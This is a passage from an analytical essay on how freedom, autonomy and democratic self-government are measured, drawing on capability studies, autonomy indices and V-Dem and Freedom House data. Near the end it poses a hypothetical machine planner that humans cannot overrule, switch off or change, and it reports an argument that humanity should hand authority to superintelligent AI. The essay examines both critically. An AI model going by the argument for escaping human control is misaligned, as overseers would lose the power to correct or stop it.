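The total hardly changes, but the most restricted group shrinks by more than two thirds, from one woman in eight to one in 26. A ministry that wanted to help those women first would not know which figure to plan for. The preferred version fits the data slightly better, but Andreassen and Di Tommaso say the choice between the two versions must ultimately rest on information or assumptions from outside the data.

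The model's treatment of education is also doubtful. In the preferred version, a university degree raises the probability of doing four or more activities by 29 percentage points, and this whole effect is attributed to preferences. But the survey had no data on income, and Andreassen and Di Tommaso acknowledge that education may partly stand in for it, since activities cost money. The model may therefore treat a woman who cannot afford the cinema as one who does not want to go. The survey did not ask about children either, and some mothers may stay in because they lack childcare. If the model counts a lack of money or childcare as a preference, its estimate that a quarter of the women are restricted is too low.

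Counting activities can also hide a restriction. Suppose a woman's partner lets her drive, shop, play sport and volunteer, but forbids her to see her friends. She does four activities, so the model assigns her the full capability set. Andreassen and Di Tommaso say the count works best when one activity can substitute for another, but her four activities plainly can't substitute for seeing her friends.

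The results for violence raise a more serious question about construct validity. Of the types of women Andreassen and Di Tommaso compared, the one least likely to be restricted (a probability of 6.6%) has a physically or sexually violent partner. Her good health, her job and living in the north explain much of this low figure, but in their preferred version the violence lowers the estimate a little further. They warn against reading this as cause and effect, and the association is not statistically significant in their other version. They suggest that some men may become violent when their partners go out more. That is plausible, but it would mean the measure can give a high score for freedom of movement to a woman whose partner beats her for going out.

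### Housing choices in the Netherlands

Kimhur took a different approach, measuring conditions that widen or narrow people's choice of housing instead of inferring their options from where they live. The study covered 5,032 adults from 2,292 Dutch households in 2017 and used one indicator for each of three dimensions:

- **Opportunity:** people are disadvantaged if at most one of a mortgage, private renting and social housing is open to them under official rules and the customs of lenders and landlords.
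- **Security:** they are disadvantaged if a minor shock, such as a rent increase or a short illness, would make it hard to pay for their housing.
- **Ability:** they are disadvantaged if they have little financial knowledge and did not learn to budget when they were young.

About a quarter of adults were disadvantaged in opportunity, and slightly fewer in each of the other dimensions. Of all adults, 41.7% had no disadvantage, 39.7% had one, 16.0% had two and 2.6% had all three. Kimhur combined these figures into an index using the Alkire-Foster method, a poverty measurement technique that counts only people whose disadvantages reach a chosen cutoff. With the cutoff at two, the method counts 18.6% of adults, who have on average about 72% of the possible disadvantages. Multiplying these two figures gives an index of 0.133.

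The opportunity indicator can detect barriers that a list of rents leaves out. Kimhur treats private renting as open only to people who have a job, some savings and a monthly income of at least four times a standard rent, or about 2,840 euros. By that rule, a jobless resident with a grant of 900 euros could not rent privately, however many cheap flats were on the market. The indicator can also overstate people's options, since someone eligible for social housing may wait years for an offer.

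Kimhur's index also ranks places differently from more familiar measures. Of the twelve Dutch provinces, Utrecht and Flevoland had the smallest shares of households with too little income for adequate housing, and they ranked close together on the condition of their homes. Yet Utrecht had the least disadvantage on the index and Flevoland had the most. A government that allocated help by income alone would probably give Flevoland low priority.

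The worst score was for adults who live with their parents, other relatives or housemates but could form their own households, a group that household statistics usually hide. Their index was 0.574, compared with 0.086 for multi-person households. Kimhur infers that the nearly 20% of these adults with all three disadvantages probably had no other choice, and that the roughly 7% with none live with others by choice.

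The data don't fully support these inferences. The survey often lacked answers from such adults, so Kimhur used the security and ability of the head of the household or the head's partner instead. A son with no savings could count as secure because his mother was. Someone with all three disadvantages may also want to live with their parents and would turn down a free flat. The index can show that such a person has few alternatives, but not that they would take a better one.

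The cutoff of two is hard to reconcile with Kimhur's own argument that opportunity, security and ability are all essential to a real choice of housing. If they are, anyone who lacks one of them should count as lacking a real choice. But under this cutoff, someone who doesn't qualify for a mortgage, private tenancy or social housing does not count as disadvantaged if they can budget and could cope with a rent increase. Lowering the cutoff to one would include this person, classify 58.3% of Dutch adults as disadvantaged, and double the index to 0.264.

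### Whether the problem can be solved at all

Silva-Leander argues that the problem of measuring capabilities is one of principle, so better data and models cannot solve it. Researchers cannot observe the options people did not choose, so they infer them from things like income and behaviour. This requires a rule about how people choose. But Sen criticised economists for relying on such rules, since people can set their own goals and act against their own interests out of commitment. For example, nobody could predict a religious fast from how much food a person has. To measure capabilities, then, researchers have to assume that people choose predictably, an assumption Sen rejects. Silva-Leander finds a similar objection in Kant, who thought that modelling ethics on natural science meant treating human action as if it followed laws of nature.

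People also create options that nobody had thought of. Silva-Leander quotes the economist Robert Sugden, who argued that no one can identify original actions in advance, because other people have not yet seen what would make those actions meaningful. If Sugden is right, no list of a person's options can be complete.

The Italian study relies on a rule about choice, but a looser one than one would expect from Silva-Leander's argument. Because of the random term, the same woman can go out one week and stay in the next even if her circumstances haven't changed. Andreassen and Di Tommaso think this partly meets Sen's objections to standard theory. The model needs to predict only how common a choice is in a group, just as a baker can estimate how much less bread to bake during a fast without knowing who will be fasting.

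Silva-Leander's objection is stronger when convictions differ between groups. Living in southern Italy lowers the estimated probability of having the full capability set by about 6 percentage points, which Andreassen and Di Tommaso think may reflect cultural norms. Some southern women may stay at home because they believe they should. The model would count their staying at home as a restriction because it does not allow region to affect preferences. Allowing region to affect only preferences would create the opposite error, treating women whose families keep them at home as if they wanted to be there.

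The argument has much less force against Kimhur's opportunity indicator. Whether a bank lends to people on temporary contracts depends on the bank, so a researcher can find out without assuming anything about what borrowers would choose. Sugden's point does not undermine the indicator either. A city can establish that no landlord will accept two pensioners even if it can't foresee that they will buy a barge together. Silva-Leander gives good reasons to doubt that anyone can measure a whole capability set, but researchers can still check whether particular options are open.

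Silva-Leander would replace measures of options with one based on Kant's idea of autonomy, which means living by laws set by one's own reason. People sometimes exercise this kind of freedom by giving up options. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so he could not follow the Sirens, and nuns take vows of poverty. A count of options would record both as losses. Silva-Leander therefore proposes measuring whether people intentionally achieve valuable aims. This is unreliable for individuals because their motives are hidden. A donor to charity, for example, may only want praise. But political communities make decisions in public, so researchers can examine their procedures and compare their laws with a constitution or a human rights convention.

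Under this proposal, someone still has to find out whether a person had other options. A vow of poverty expresses a nun's freedom only if she could have refused to take it, and Silva-Leander accepts this precondition. Assessing freedom at the level of the community would also miss much of what the Italian study was designed to detect, since a country can make its laws by fair procedures while many men prevent their partners from going out.

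The city could test some options directly. It could have people with a grant-holder's income and references apply for the 12 dwellings on its list, and record how many landlords would accept them. But this would test only one applicant at a time. Robeyns, drawing on the economist Kaushik Basu, points out that what a person can do depends on what others choose. If a family can pay for only one child's higher education, the youngest child has that opportunity only if none of the older ones has taken it. Similarly, the test could show that any one of a thousand grant-holders could rent any of the 12 dwellings, although most would have to live somewhere else.

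## Feeling free and governing one's own life

City officials may know which landlords would accept a resident without knowing whether the resident feels free or lives where they do for their own reasons. They can use surveys to find out, but surveys often conflate three things. Satisfaction with one's freedom is a judgement about whether one has enough of it. Felt control is the belief that one's choices decide how one's life turns out. Autonomy of motive means acting for reasons one accepts as one's own. A nurse who took up the work out of conviction has autonomous motives even if a manager sets every shift. An heir who could do almost anything but studies law to avoid disappointing a parent has plenty of control and little autonomy of motive, yet either the heir or the nurse might be satisfied with their freedom.

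### Satisfaction and felt control

The best-known figures on satisfaction with freedom come from the Gallup World Poll. It asks people whether they are satisfied or dissatisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives, and a country's score is the percentage who are satisfied. Gallup's *People Worldwide More Satisfied With Their Freedom in Life* (2026) gives a median of 82% across 138 countries in 2025, up from 71% two decades earlier. The Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* ranks countries only by how people rate their own lives, and uses the sense of freedom as one of six factors to explain the differences.

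Satisfaction with freedom is a poor guide to political freedom. It was 48% in Greece, which ranks high on outside measures of freedom, and above 90% in Vietnam, Cambodia, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, which rank very low. Gallup suggests that people answer with their daily lives in mind, not their political rights, and that some may feel pressure to say they are satisfied. Satisfaction with freedom is also closely correlated with how people feel about their household finances. This could be because money gives people real options or because people with money worries are gloomier about everything, and the survey question can't distinguish between these explanations.

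World Values Survey interviewers tell respondents that some people feel they have "completely free choice and control", while others feel that what they do "has no real effect" on what happens to them. Respondents then rate how much "freedom of choice and control" they have over the way their lives turn out, from 1 (none at all) to 10 (a great deal). The blog post *Who Feels Free* (Exploring the Problem Space, 2022) quotes the question in full.

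This scale runs from helplessness to free choice, but the two are not opposites. A prisoner with few choices may know exactly how good behaviour will shorten the sentence, while a freelance actor may choose every audition and believe that luck decides who gets the part. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), an entry in a catalogue of household surveys, lists the answers of 1,200 people interviewed in Iraq in 2018. About 42% chose 8 or higher and 30% chose 5 or lower. The most common answer was 5, which could come from someone with moderate choice and control, or from someone with many options who doubts that choosing makes much difference.

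### The Relative Autonomy Index

The Relative Autonomy Index measures people's motives for acting. It comes from self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, which orders motives by how far people have made them their own. *Measuring Autonomy* (Vaz, Alkire and colleagues, 2019) uses exercise as an example. Someone who exercises because their partner will be upset otherwise has an external motive. If they do it so that friends won't think badly of them, the motive is "introjected", meaning that they have absorbed the pressure without agreeing with it. The motive is autonomous if they exercise because it matters for their health, because they see themselves as a person who exercises, or because it is fun.

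In a survey of rural Bangladesh, Vaz and colleagues used one question for each of the three groups of motives. Respondents answered all three questions for each area of life, such as growing crops or spending on the household.

| Motive | What the respondent rates from 1 (never true) to 4 (always true) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| External | Acting to avoid punishment or gain a reward | −2 |
| Introjected | Acting to avoid blame or to be well spoken of | −1 |
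| Autonomous | Acting on one's own values or interests | +3 |

The index is the weighted sum 3A − 2E − I, where A, E and I are the ratings for autonomous, external and introjected motives. It runs from −9 to +9, and a positive score means the person's motives in that area are mostly their own. Because the weights add to zero, anyone who gives the same rating to all three questions scores 0, so people who agree with everything don't get a high score. But this also means that someone who acts from both strong conviction and strong fear scores the same as someone with hardly any motive at all.

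*Measuring Women's Autonomy in Chad Using the Relative Autonomy Index* (Vaz, Pratley and Alkire, 2015) describes Miriam, whose family pushed her hard to take a factory job. The work is dull and dangerous, and she does it only for the salary and her standing in the family. She rates external motives 4, introjected motives 3 and autonomous motives 1, so her score is (3 × 1) − (2 × 4) − 3 = −8.

The example also shows a weakness in the measure, because working for a salary that is very important to Miriam counts as external control, just as working under threat would. If the question covered only punishment, and Miriam rated it 1, her score would rise to −2. In several areas of life in the Chad survey, including paid work, Vaz and colleagues found that people who said they acted for a benefit or reward also tended to report autonomous motives, so they dropped the statement about rewards in those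 areas. The Bangladesh question still combines reward with punishment.

### How the index performed in the field

The 2012 Chad survey covered 6,232 women and 3,365 men. Respondents did not clearly distinguish external from introjected motives, so Vaz and colleagues merged the two and used weights of −3 and +3. The simpler index correlated at 0.95 or more with the original. Women's motives were on average less autonomous than men's in every area compared except major household purchases.

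Respondents also rated their satisfaction with their free choice and control, and placed themselves on a ladder by how much control they felt they had. The correlation between women's index scores and their satisfaction was at most 0.10. Neither men's nor women's index scores correlated significantly with the ladder in any area of life. This is the best evidence that satisfaction, felt control and autonomy of motive are different constructs. It isn't conclusive, because two noisy indicators of the same construct can also correlate weakly, and some of the motive questions were unreliable. For household purchases, people often answered questions about the same kind of motive inconsistently.

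Research in Chad and Bangladesh found that education and income were poor substitutes for measuring autonomy directly. *Developing an Instrument to Measure Autonomy* (Prasad-Aleyamma and Dutta, 2026) reports a different result from a 2018 survey of 600 middle- and upper-income households in Delhi. Its autonomy index correlated at 0.44 with a woman's education and at 0.54 with her power over household decisions. When the researchers surveyed 200 of the women again, their answers were largely consistent.

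Delhi may be different, but the formula could also explain part of the gap. Prasad-Aleyamma and Dutta used ratings from 1 to 5 and weights of −3, −2 and +3, which don't add up to zero. With one statement of each kind, a woman who strongly agrees with all three scores −10, and one who strongly disagrees with all three scores −2. If women with less schooling agree more readily with whatever an interviewer reads out, they will seem less autonomous regardless of their motives.

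### Different scores in different parts of life

In 2010, Tinonin surveyed 136 women in a village in Uttar Pradesh, northern India (*Constructing validity for capabilities-related indicators*). The median score was +6 for household duties, −3 for responding to a health crisis and −9, the lowest possible, for moving around the community. Averaging these three medians gives −2, which hides how much the scores differ between areas of the women's lives.

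The high score for household duties (+6) shows that the women endorsed this work, but the index doesn't measure whether they could have refused it. Almost all of them said the work was important and valuable, but 58% also said they had no choice about it because nobody else would do it. A measure of capability might have put the same women near the bottom.

Unlike medians, correlations can show whether the same women rank high in every area. In the Chad data, women's scores in different areas of life correlated at less than 0.40, so a woman's rank in one was a weak guide to her rank in another. The data don't support Tinonin's conclusion that women with more resources tend to have less autonomy. The correlation between household wealth and autonomy in moving around was only −0.09, which could easily be due to chance. Wealthier women had slightly more autonomous motives in responding to a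 health crisis, with a correlation of 0.19.

### Separating the parts of autonomy

Burchardt, Evans and Holder (2010) tried to include people's options as well as their motives. *Measuring Inequality*, their British study for the Government Equalities Office, divides autonomy into three components, all of which are needed for complete autonomy: reflecting on one's own situation, making decisions or willingly delegating them, and having a wide range of good options. Low expectations can prevent reflection, passivity or coercion can keep people from making decisions, and poverty or lack of advice can narrow their options.

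The method is a sequence of questions about one area of life, such as paying bills and buying large appliances. Respondents say how good the situation is, who normally decides, whether their own views carry equal weight, and how important an improvement would be. Those who want an improvement then say what prevents it. Possible answers include debt, poor health, pressure from others and lack of self-confidence.

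The researchers piloted the questions on 1,071 people. In the highest social class, 47% said they worked too much, but this class also reported high choice and control over employment. Burchardt and colleagues suggest that these people may have chosen their long hours. *Public policy and inequalities of choice and autonomy* (2014) reports that disabled people in the UK were more likely to face constraints on every component, and that low social class and lack of qualifications were risk factors for constraints on several.

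Reflection was the hardest component to measure. Burchardt and Holder (2012), in *Developing Survey Measures of Inequality of Autonomy in the UK*, tested the questions in interviews with 34 people, who found it easier to talk about decisions and options than about reflection. This is not surprising, since one question was whether they made major household purchases "in harmony with my most profound values", and few people have profound values about such purchases. Lowered expectations showed up only indirectly, in combinations of answers. For example, someone who has no say over the household's money and sees no need for improvement may have given up hoping for one, or may trust their partner to manage the money.

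### Do people adjust to a lack of freedom?

Critics of surveys like these say that adaptive preferences, which have adjusted to a restricted life, distort the answers. Their argument has two premises:

1. People who live under a restriction for a long time come to want and expect less of what it rules out.
2. When an interviewer asks how free they are, they judge by what they want and expect.
3. Therefore their answers make them seem freer than they are, and surveys understate unfreedom.

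If an analyst wants to know how satisfied people are, a woman who has adjusted to her circumstances and says she is satisfied has answered correctly. Her answer misleads only when the analyst uses it to measure her options or her autonomy.

The first premise has some support from Uttar Pradesh, where 89% of the women were satisfied or very satisfied with their lives, although almost all needed permission to go out. The index was meant to detect restrictions that such satisfaction can hide, by asking people why they act as they do, but it may not work when they have fully accepted the restriction. Gram, Morrison and colleagues (2016), in *Validating an Agency-based Tool for Measuring Women's Empowerment*, tested it on two samples of about 510 women each in rural Nepal. Self-determination theory treats internal and external motives as opposite ends of a scale, but in the first sample the two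 had a correlation of 0.64, so women who reported acting under pressure also tended to report acting out of conviction. Gram and colleagues take this as a sign of adaptive preferences, and warn that high scores for internal motives may reflect "internalized oppression".

The two kinds of motive may instead be correlated because some women misunderstood the question. When the researchers asked a few women to explain their answers, some took "personally important" to mean "necessary". One agreed that housework was personally important to her because she was the only person who did it. If women understand a question about values as one about necessity, their scores for the two kinds of motive will rise together even if their preferences haven't adapted. Much of the variation in scores also came from differences between interviewers. The correlation remained after the researchers adjusted for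 this, but that adjustment can't correct for a misunderstood question or for women who agree with everything.

The second premise looks weaker, at least for specific questions. Almost all the women in Uttar Pradesh who were satisfied with their lives also reported that they had to ask permission to go out, and their median score of −9 reflects that restriction. Of those who were satisfied or very satisfied, 77 wanted to change something in their lives and 44 did not. Disabled people in Britain, many of whom have had years to adjust, still report more constraints than other people do. So adaptation seems to affect people's answers about general satisfaction much more than their answers about who makes decisions and what constrains them.

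Even general satisfaction can change a great deal. In the Gallup data, it rose by 54 percentage points in Kosovo and fell by 16 in the United States between 2006 and 2025. These changes are hard to interpret because expectations may have changed along with people's actual freedom. It would be better to follow the same people before and after a restriction began or ended, which none of these surveys did.

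### Is it paternalistic to doubt the answers?

Critics often object that the adaptive preference argument lets researchers overrule anyone whose answers they dislike. For example, a woman may say she prefers to stay at home, and a researcher who has never lived in her village may decide she doesn't mean it. Gram and colleagues give several reasons why she might mean it. Going out with a companion can be a sensible protection against harassment, women who follow local norms may gain respect and family support, and walking alone may be a sign of poverty rather than independence. A person can also freely leave a decision to someone who knows or cares more about it.

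Some of the Delhi results suggest that women can accept a restriction while still being aware of what they give up. The more a woman's reasons for asking permission to go out were her own, the less satisfied she was with her autonomy (a correlation of −0.28) and the more satisfied with her relationships (0.21). This looks more like a conscious compromise than a loss of desire for more freedom, although correlations alone can't establish that.

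Officials who would choose for people because their preferences are adaptive face a strong charge of paternalism. The charge is much weaker against people who only doubt that satisfaction measures options. If the city lifts the ban on visitors in its assigned building, a resident who likes the quiet need not invite anybody. Anand, Santos and Smith (2008) make a similar point about the right to vote, which may be worth having even for people who would rather not have it. Opening options costs money, though, and a city that pays for ones nobody wants has less to spend on what residents ask for. The city can often avoid this problem by asking more specific questions. When the women in Uttar Pradesh were asked what they would need from a government programme, they named education, health care, work and better living standards, which showed that something was missing without anybody having to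 overrule their answers.

### Contented with few options, discontented with many

Suppose one resident of the invented city lives in the assigned room, has no alternative and likes living there. Another has the cash grant and can choose among 12 dwellings, but lives near an ailing father mainly out of guilt and resents it. They might answer as follows.

| Measure | Contented resident | Discontented resident |
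|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with freedom to choose | Yes | No |
| Felt control, from 1 to 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Relative Autonomy Index for where they live | 12 − 2 − 1 = +9 | 6 − 4 − 4 = −2 |
| Dwellings available | 1 | 12 |

The contented resident scores higher than the other resident on the three survey measures but lower on the count of dwellings. Both results are correct, because the contented resident has fewer options but is more at ease with their life, and averaging the four rows would hide this difference.

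None of the rows shows why the first resident is contented. They might have chosen this room whatever else was on offer, or they might have stopped wanting a flat after 20 landlords had turned them down. The city could learn more by offering them the same 12 dwellings, with time to visit and someone to help with the applications. If they moved, their earlier contentment had probably depended on having nowhere else to go. If they stayed, they would at least have had a choice, though a person worn down by refusals might turn down the offer too. The British question about what stands in the way could help, because one of its answers is lack of self-confidence.

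More dwellings would raise the count for the discontented resident but would probably leave the score at −2. Paying someone to look after the father two days a week might raise the score, even though the count would stay the same.

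## Collective self-government

The contented resident and the discontented one live under the same housing rules, and none of the survey measures shows whether they could change those rules. The power to change them, collective self-government, belongs to a group, so analysts cannot calculate it by adding up each member's autonomy. Every resident of the city's building might decide all ten household matters and still have no say in whether the city closes the building. Residents could also exercise collective self-government by voting 60 to 40 to ban overnight visitors, which would reduce the autonomy of everyone who wanted visitors.

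Collective self-government also differs from good government. A competent official can repair the heating without consulting the residents, and a committee the residents elected can spend the heating budget on something else. In *V-Dem Methodology v16*, Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026) warn against confusing measures of democracy with measures of governance, although the two overlap. If a democracy index gave points for good schools, it would reward something an unelected ruler can also provide.

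### The benevolent planner

Suppose a machine sets every policy in a country. It surveys people every day about what they want, predicts the effects of its policies well, and leaves everyone free to speak, organise and choose among many homes and jobs. Everyone is satisfied, but nobody can overrule the machine, switch it off or change its aims.

The measures of personal freedom would show nothing wrong. People would have many dwellings to choose from, report satisfaction with their freedom and feel in control of their lives. If they lived by their own values, they would also score well on the Relative Autonomy Index.

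The philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) argues that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their choices at will. Pettit calls being subject to such a power domination, and gives the example of a slave whose kindly master never interferes. If freedom were only the absence of interference, the slave would be free for as long as the master stayed kind. Pettit thinks the slave is unfree throughout, because everything depends on the master's goodwill. A government interferes with everyone through taxes and laws, and in Pettit's view it avoids dominating them only if they share equally in controlling it. The planner's subjects have influence over policy when they state their wishes, but they don't have this control, because the machine decides how much those wishes count.

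Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter, who both defend negative freedom, reply that a theory of interference can already explain the slave's position. The slave can go out, and can insult the master, but probably can't do both, so some combinations of actions are unavailable. If the master would never interfere, whatever the slave did, Kramer and Carter see no loss of freedom. This reply is strongest against the planner, which would not interfere out of anger. Thomas Simpson's "The Impossibility of Republican Freedom" (2017) adds that Pettit's standard may be impossible to meet, since enough citizens acting together could always dominate the rest.

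These critics may be right about freedom, but the planner's subjects still lack self-government because they cannot change the rules. An indicator of self-government therefore has to cover powers that people have but may never use.

### From expert answers to an index

The Varieties of Democracy project, or V-Dem, is the most detailed attempt to measure such powers. Many of its 531 indicators cannot be looked up, so the project asks experts, about 85% of whom are academics. One question is whether a country is free from political killings. Answers run from 0 (the authorities systematically kill opponents) to 4 (such killings do not occur).

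About five experts answer each question for each country and year, working independently. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, explain how the project combines their answers. Let z be the true level of freedom from political killings in one country and year. An expert perceives z plus a random error, whose typical size for that expert is σ. The expert then gives answer k if the perceived level falls between two personal thresholds, so that

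Pr(k) = F((upper − z)/σ) − F((lower − z)/σ),

where "lower" and "upper" are the thresholds on either side of answer k, and F gives the probability that a standardised error is below a given value.

If z is 1, σ is 0.5 and errors follow a normal distribution, a lenient expert who gives at least a 3 whenever they perceive a level above 0.5 has an 84% chance of doing so. A strict expert whose threshold is 1.5 has a 16% chance. A simple average of the answers would therefore make a country look worse if its experts were strict. V-Dem's model estimates the thresholds, the errors and z together, and gives less weight to experts whose answers seem erratic.

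To compare experts' thresholds across countries, V-Dem has some experts rate a second country and asks all of them to rate short descriptions of imaginary countries. Where these shared ratings are sparse, the model relies on the experts' average answers and cannot correct for one country's experts being stricter than another's. The model also holds each expert's thresholds fixed over time, so if experts everywhere became stricter in the same year, it would show a fall in democracy.

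V-Dem calculates each index 900 times from plausible values of its components, then reports the median and an interval containing the most probable 68% of results. To avoid false certainty about stable countries, Pemstein and colleagues' model treats a period in which no expert changes a rating as a single observation. An expert who gives a country top marks for 50 years has probably made only one judgement.

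According to V-Dem, when two intervals do not overlap, the difference is not a result of measurement error. This is a lenient rule for 68% intervals. If two scores have independent errors of equal size, their intervals will not overlap about 16% of the time even when nothing has changed.

The Electoral Democracy Index combines five components, each scored from 0 to 1: elected officials (O), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A), suffrage (S), and freedom of expression and information (E). The formula is

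½ (O × C × A × S × E) + ½ (O/8 + C/4 + A/4 + S/8 + E/4).

The product reflects the view that every component is necessary. For example, universal suffrage matters little if the government rigs the count. The weighted average lets strength in one component offset weakness in another. Coppedge and colleagues illustrate this with Switzerland before 1971, when women could not vote in national elections. They judge it less undemocratic than Mussolini's Italy, because Swiss women could still protest, form associations and read independent newspapers. The project found no strong reason to prefer either view, so it weights them equally.

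The choice makes little difference for real countries, where the components tend to rise and fall together. The official index correlates at 0.94 to 0.99 with several alternatives, including a pure product and a pure average. But the choice matters a great deal for the planner's country. The table assumes that the other four components all score 1.

| What the planner's subjects elect | Elected officials | Product | Weighted average | Index |
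|---|---|---|---|---|
| A council that can only advise | 0 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.44 |
| A president and parliament who must sign whatever the machine proposes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

With the advisory council, the country scores just under 0.5, roughly the level at which countries tend to count as minimal electoral democracies. With the powerless parliament, it could get a perfect score, because a country can score well on elected officials by meeting formal criteria. In both cases, the people have no power over the machine. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which also covers the rule of law, civil liberties and checks on the executive, might reflect this better, but only if the experts recognised the machine as the real executive.

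### The 2026 reports

By V-Dem's count, the world had 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, and 74% of people lived in the autocracies. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) also shows how much the global trend depends on weighting. If every country counts equally, the average Liberal Democracy Index has fallen by 10% since 2012, to its 1995 level. If countries are weighted by population, it has fallen by 30% since 2003, to its 1978 level. Weighting by population seems better for measuring how many people govern themselves, but it lets a few very large countries dominate the result.

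One of those countries is the United States, where the index fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. Most of the fall came in 2025, when the country dropped from 20th to 51st place and the component for legislative checks on the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61. The electoral components held steady, partly because experts re-score elections only in election years, so the 2025 figure still relies on the 2024 vote, which Nord and colleagues call free and fair.

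Freedom House, a research and advocacy organisation in Washington, uses a simpler method. Its analysts score each country from 0 to 4 on 25 questions, for a maximum total of 100. Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports that conditions worsened in 54 countries and improved in 35. It rates countries with 21% of the world's people as Free, down from 46% two decades ago. V-Dem's experts see the most widespread decline in freedom of expression. Similarly, Freedom House's *After 20 Years of Global Decline* (2026) lists media freedom, personal expression and due process as having suffered most.

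The checklist is easier to follow than V-Dem's model, but it has no intervals to show a score's uncertainty. It also mixes constructs. Its 10 questions on political rights and 15 on civil liberties include questions about corruption (good government) and about freedom to marry, travel and own property (personal autonomy). The benevolent planner's country could score 0 on political rights and 60 on civil liberties, which would give it 60 points out of 100 and a rating of Partly Free.

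### Is the decline real?

In 2023 two political scientists questioned whether the world was becoming less democratic at all. Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, set expert ratings aside and looked at things that anyone can check, such as how incumbents perform in elections. They found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. Their argument runs as follows:

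1. If democracy were declining widely, rulers should be losing elections less often, evading limits on their power more often, and so on.
2. Objective indicators show little sign of this.
3. Expert ratings nevertheless show a decline, and experts may be influenced by alarming news.
4. So the ratings do not justify the claim that democracy is in global decline.

Bias could also reinforce itself. Experts who read that democracy is failing worldwide might rate their own countries lower, and the next global average would seem to confirm what they had read. V-Dem's model, with its fixed thresholds, would not remove this bias.

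Most replies dispute the first premise, because modern leaders can weaken a democracy without rigging elections, for example by intimidating judges or buying up television stations. Freedom House's reply, *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, attributes the disagreement to the range of indicators each side uses. The philosopher of science Crasnow (2025) notes in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* that Little and Meng start from a "quasi-minimalist" idea of democracy, which favours things that are easy to observe. Little and Meng accept that there may be a decline only judgement can detect, but think the existing evidence doesn't establish one.

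Objective indicators can mislead too. One party governed Botswana for nearly six decades, until it lost the 2024 election and handed over power peacefully. Before then, the country would have scored zero on a count of changes in government, although V-Dem had classed it as a democracy for more than 50 years. A party that never loses may be popular or impossible to remove, and election results alone are often not enough to tell which. In the United States, the governing party also lost in 2024, which counts as a good sign on such measures, but checks on the president weakened the following year.

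Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, tried to combine the two approaches. They used easily observed facts to predict the major indices' scores, then examined the trend in the predictions. They found a smaller and later decline than some of the original indices show. This is probably the fairest summary of the evidence up to that point, though the method would understate damage that leaves few observable traces, and none of these studies covers 2025.

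Democratic Erosion (2025), a guide to these measures, advises choosing between subjective and objective ones according to the question. Subjective ratings have more potential for bias, and objective ones may miss what is hard to measure. The danger is greater for a policy model, because a government that optimises a score has a reason to hold the elections that count towards it and to weaken whatever the score leaves out.

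### Whether people feel they have a say

Governments can also ask citizens directly. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, asks people to rate from 0 to 10 how much their political system allows "people like you" to have a say in what the government does, and it counts 6 or more as confident. The OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026) reports that, on average across 33 member countries, 31% were confident in 2025 and 52% were not. Switzerland, where citizens regularly vote on national laws, was the only one where more than half were confident (65%).

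Yet 68% said that voting in elections has a moderate or significant influence on what governments do. The OECD concludes that voting is no longer enough for people to feel heard. That may be true, but the wording of the questions could explain part of the gap. Someone who thinks voting has a "moderate" influence counts towards the 68% but could easily rate their overall say 4 or 5, which would leave them out of the 31%.

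The survey helps show which groups lack a voice. Of people on low incomes, 43% said elected officials do not care about people like them, compared with 35% of those on higher incomes. The figures were 44% for women and 36% for men. These gaps matter on Pettit's view because it requires people to share control equally. A national score for free elections would not show them.

Feeling heard is also closely linked to trust. The OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) reports a 47-percentage-point gap in trust between people who feel they have a say and people who do not. The direction of causation is unclear, since people who already trust a government may be more likely to believe that it listens.

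A smaller result in the same survey casts doubt on whether these questions measure self-government. People who said that officials do not care were 16 points less likely than others to trust the national government, while those who said they lacked opportunities to talk to officials were only 3 points less likely. If people care more about having a sympathetic government than about having ways to reach it, the planner would score extremely well on these questions. It asks everybody what they want and acts on the answers, so its subjects might report having more say than the Swiss do.

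A better question for this purpose would be whether a majority could stop a policy that the government was determined to keep. Analysts could ask citizens this and compare their answers with the law and with past cases. Under the planner, honest and well-informed citizens would have to say no, even if they were happy.

### An early attempt to optimise a democratic attitude

Researchers have turned a measure from political science into an objective for an AI system. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2024), Chenyan Jia, Michelle Lam and colleagues scored political posts by how strongly each promoted anti-democratic attitudes that social scientists measure in surveys, such as support for partisan violence and undemocratic practices. They then moved the high-scoring posts down in an experimental social media feed.

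In the first experiment, people scored the posts, and 1,380 American partisans read the feeds. Those whose feeds ranked the worst posts lower felt less hostile to the other party, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and used the feed as much as before. The researchers then wrote the survey definitions into instructions for the language model GPT-4. Its scores correlated at 0.75 with the human ones, and an experiment that used GPT-4's scores with 558 people found an effect of the same size.

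The work showed that a language model could apply a survey construct to thousands of posts, a task that had previously required human coders. But the outcome it measured was lower partisan animosity, which is different from self-government. People who despise their opponents can still share power with them and hand over office after losing. The planner's subjects have nothing to compete for, so they might feel no animosity at all. A government that used this objective to measure democracy could raise its score by hiding angry posts about a stolen election.

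### Handing decisions to AI

The idea of a benevolent planner became more of a practical political question in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that curing cancer in exchange for all future agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

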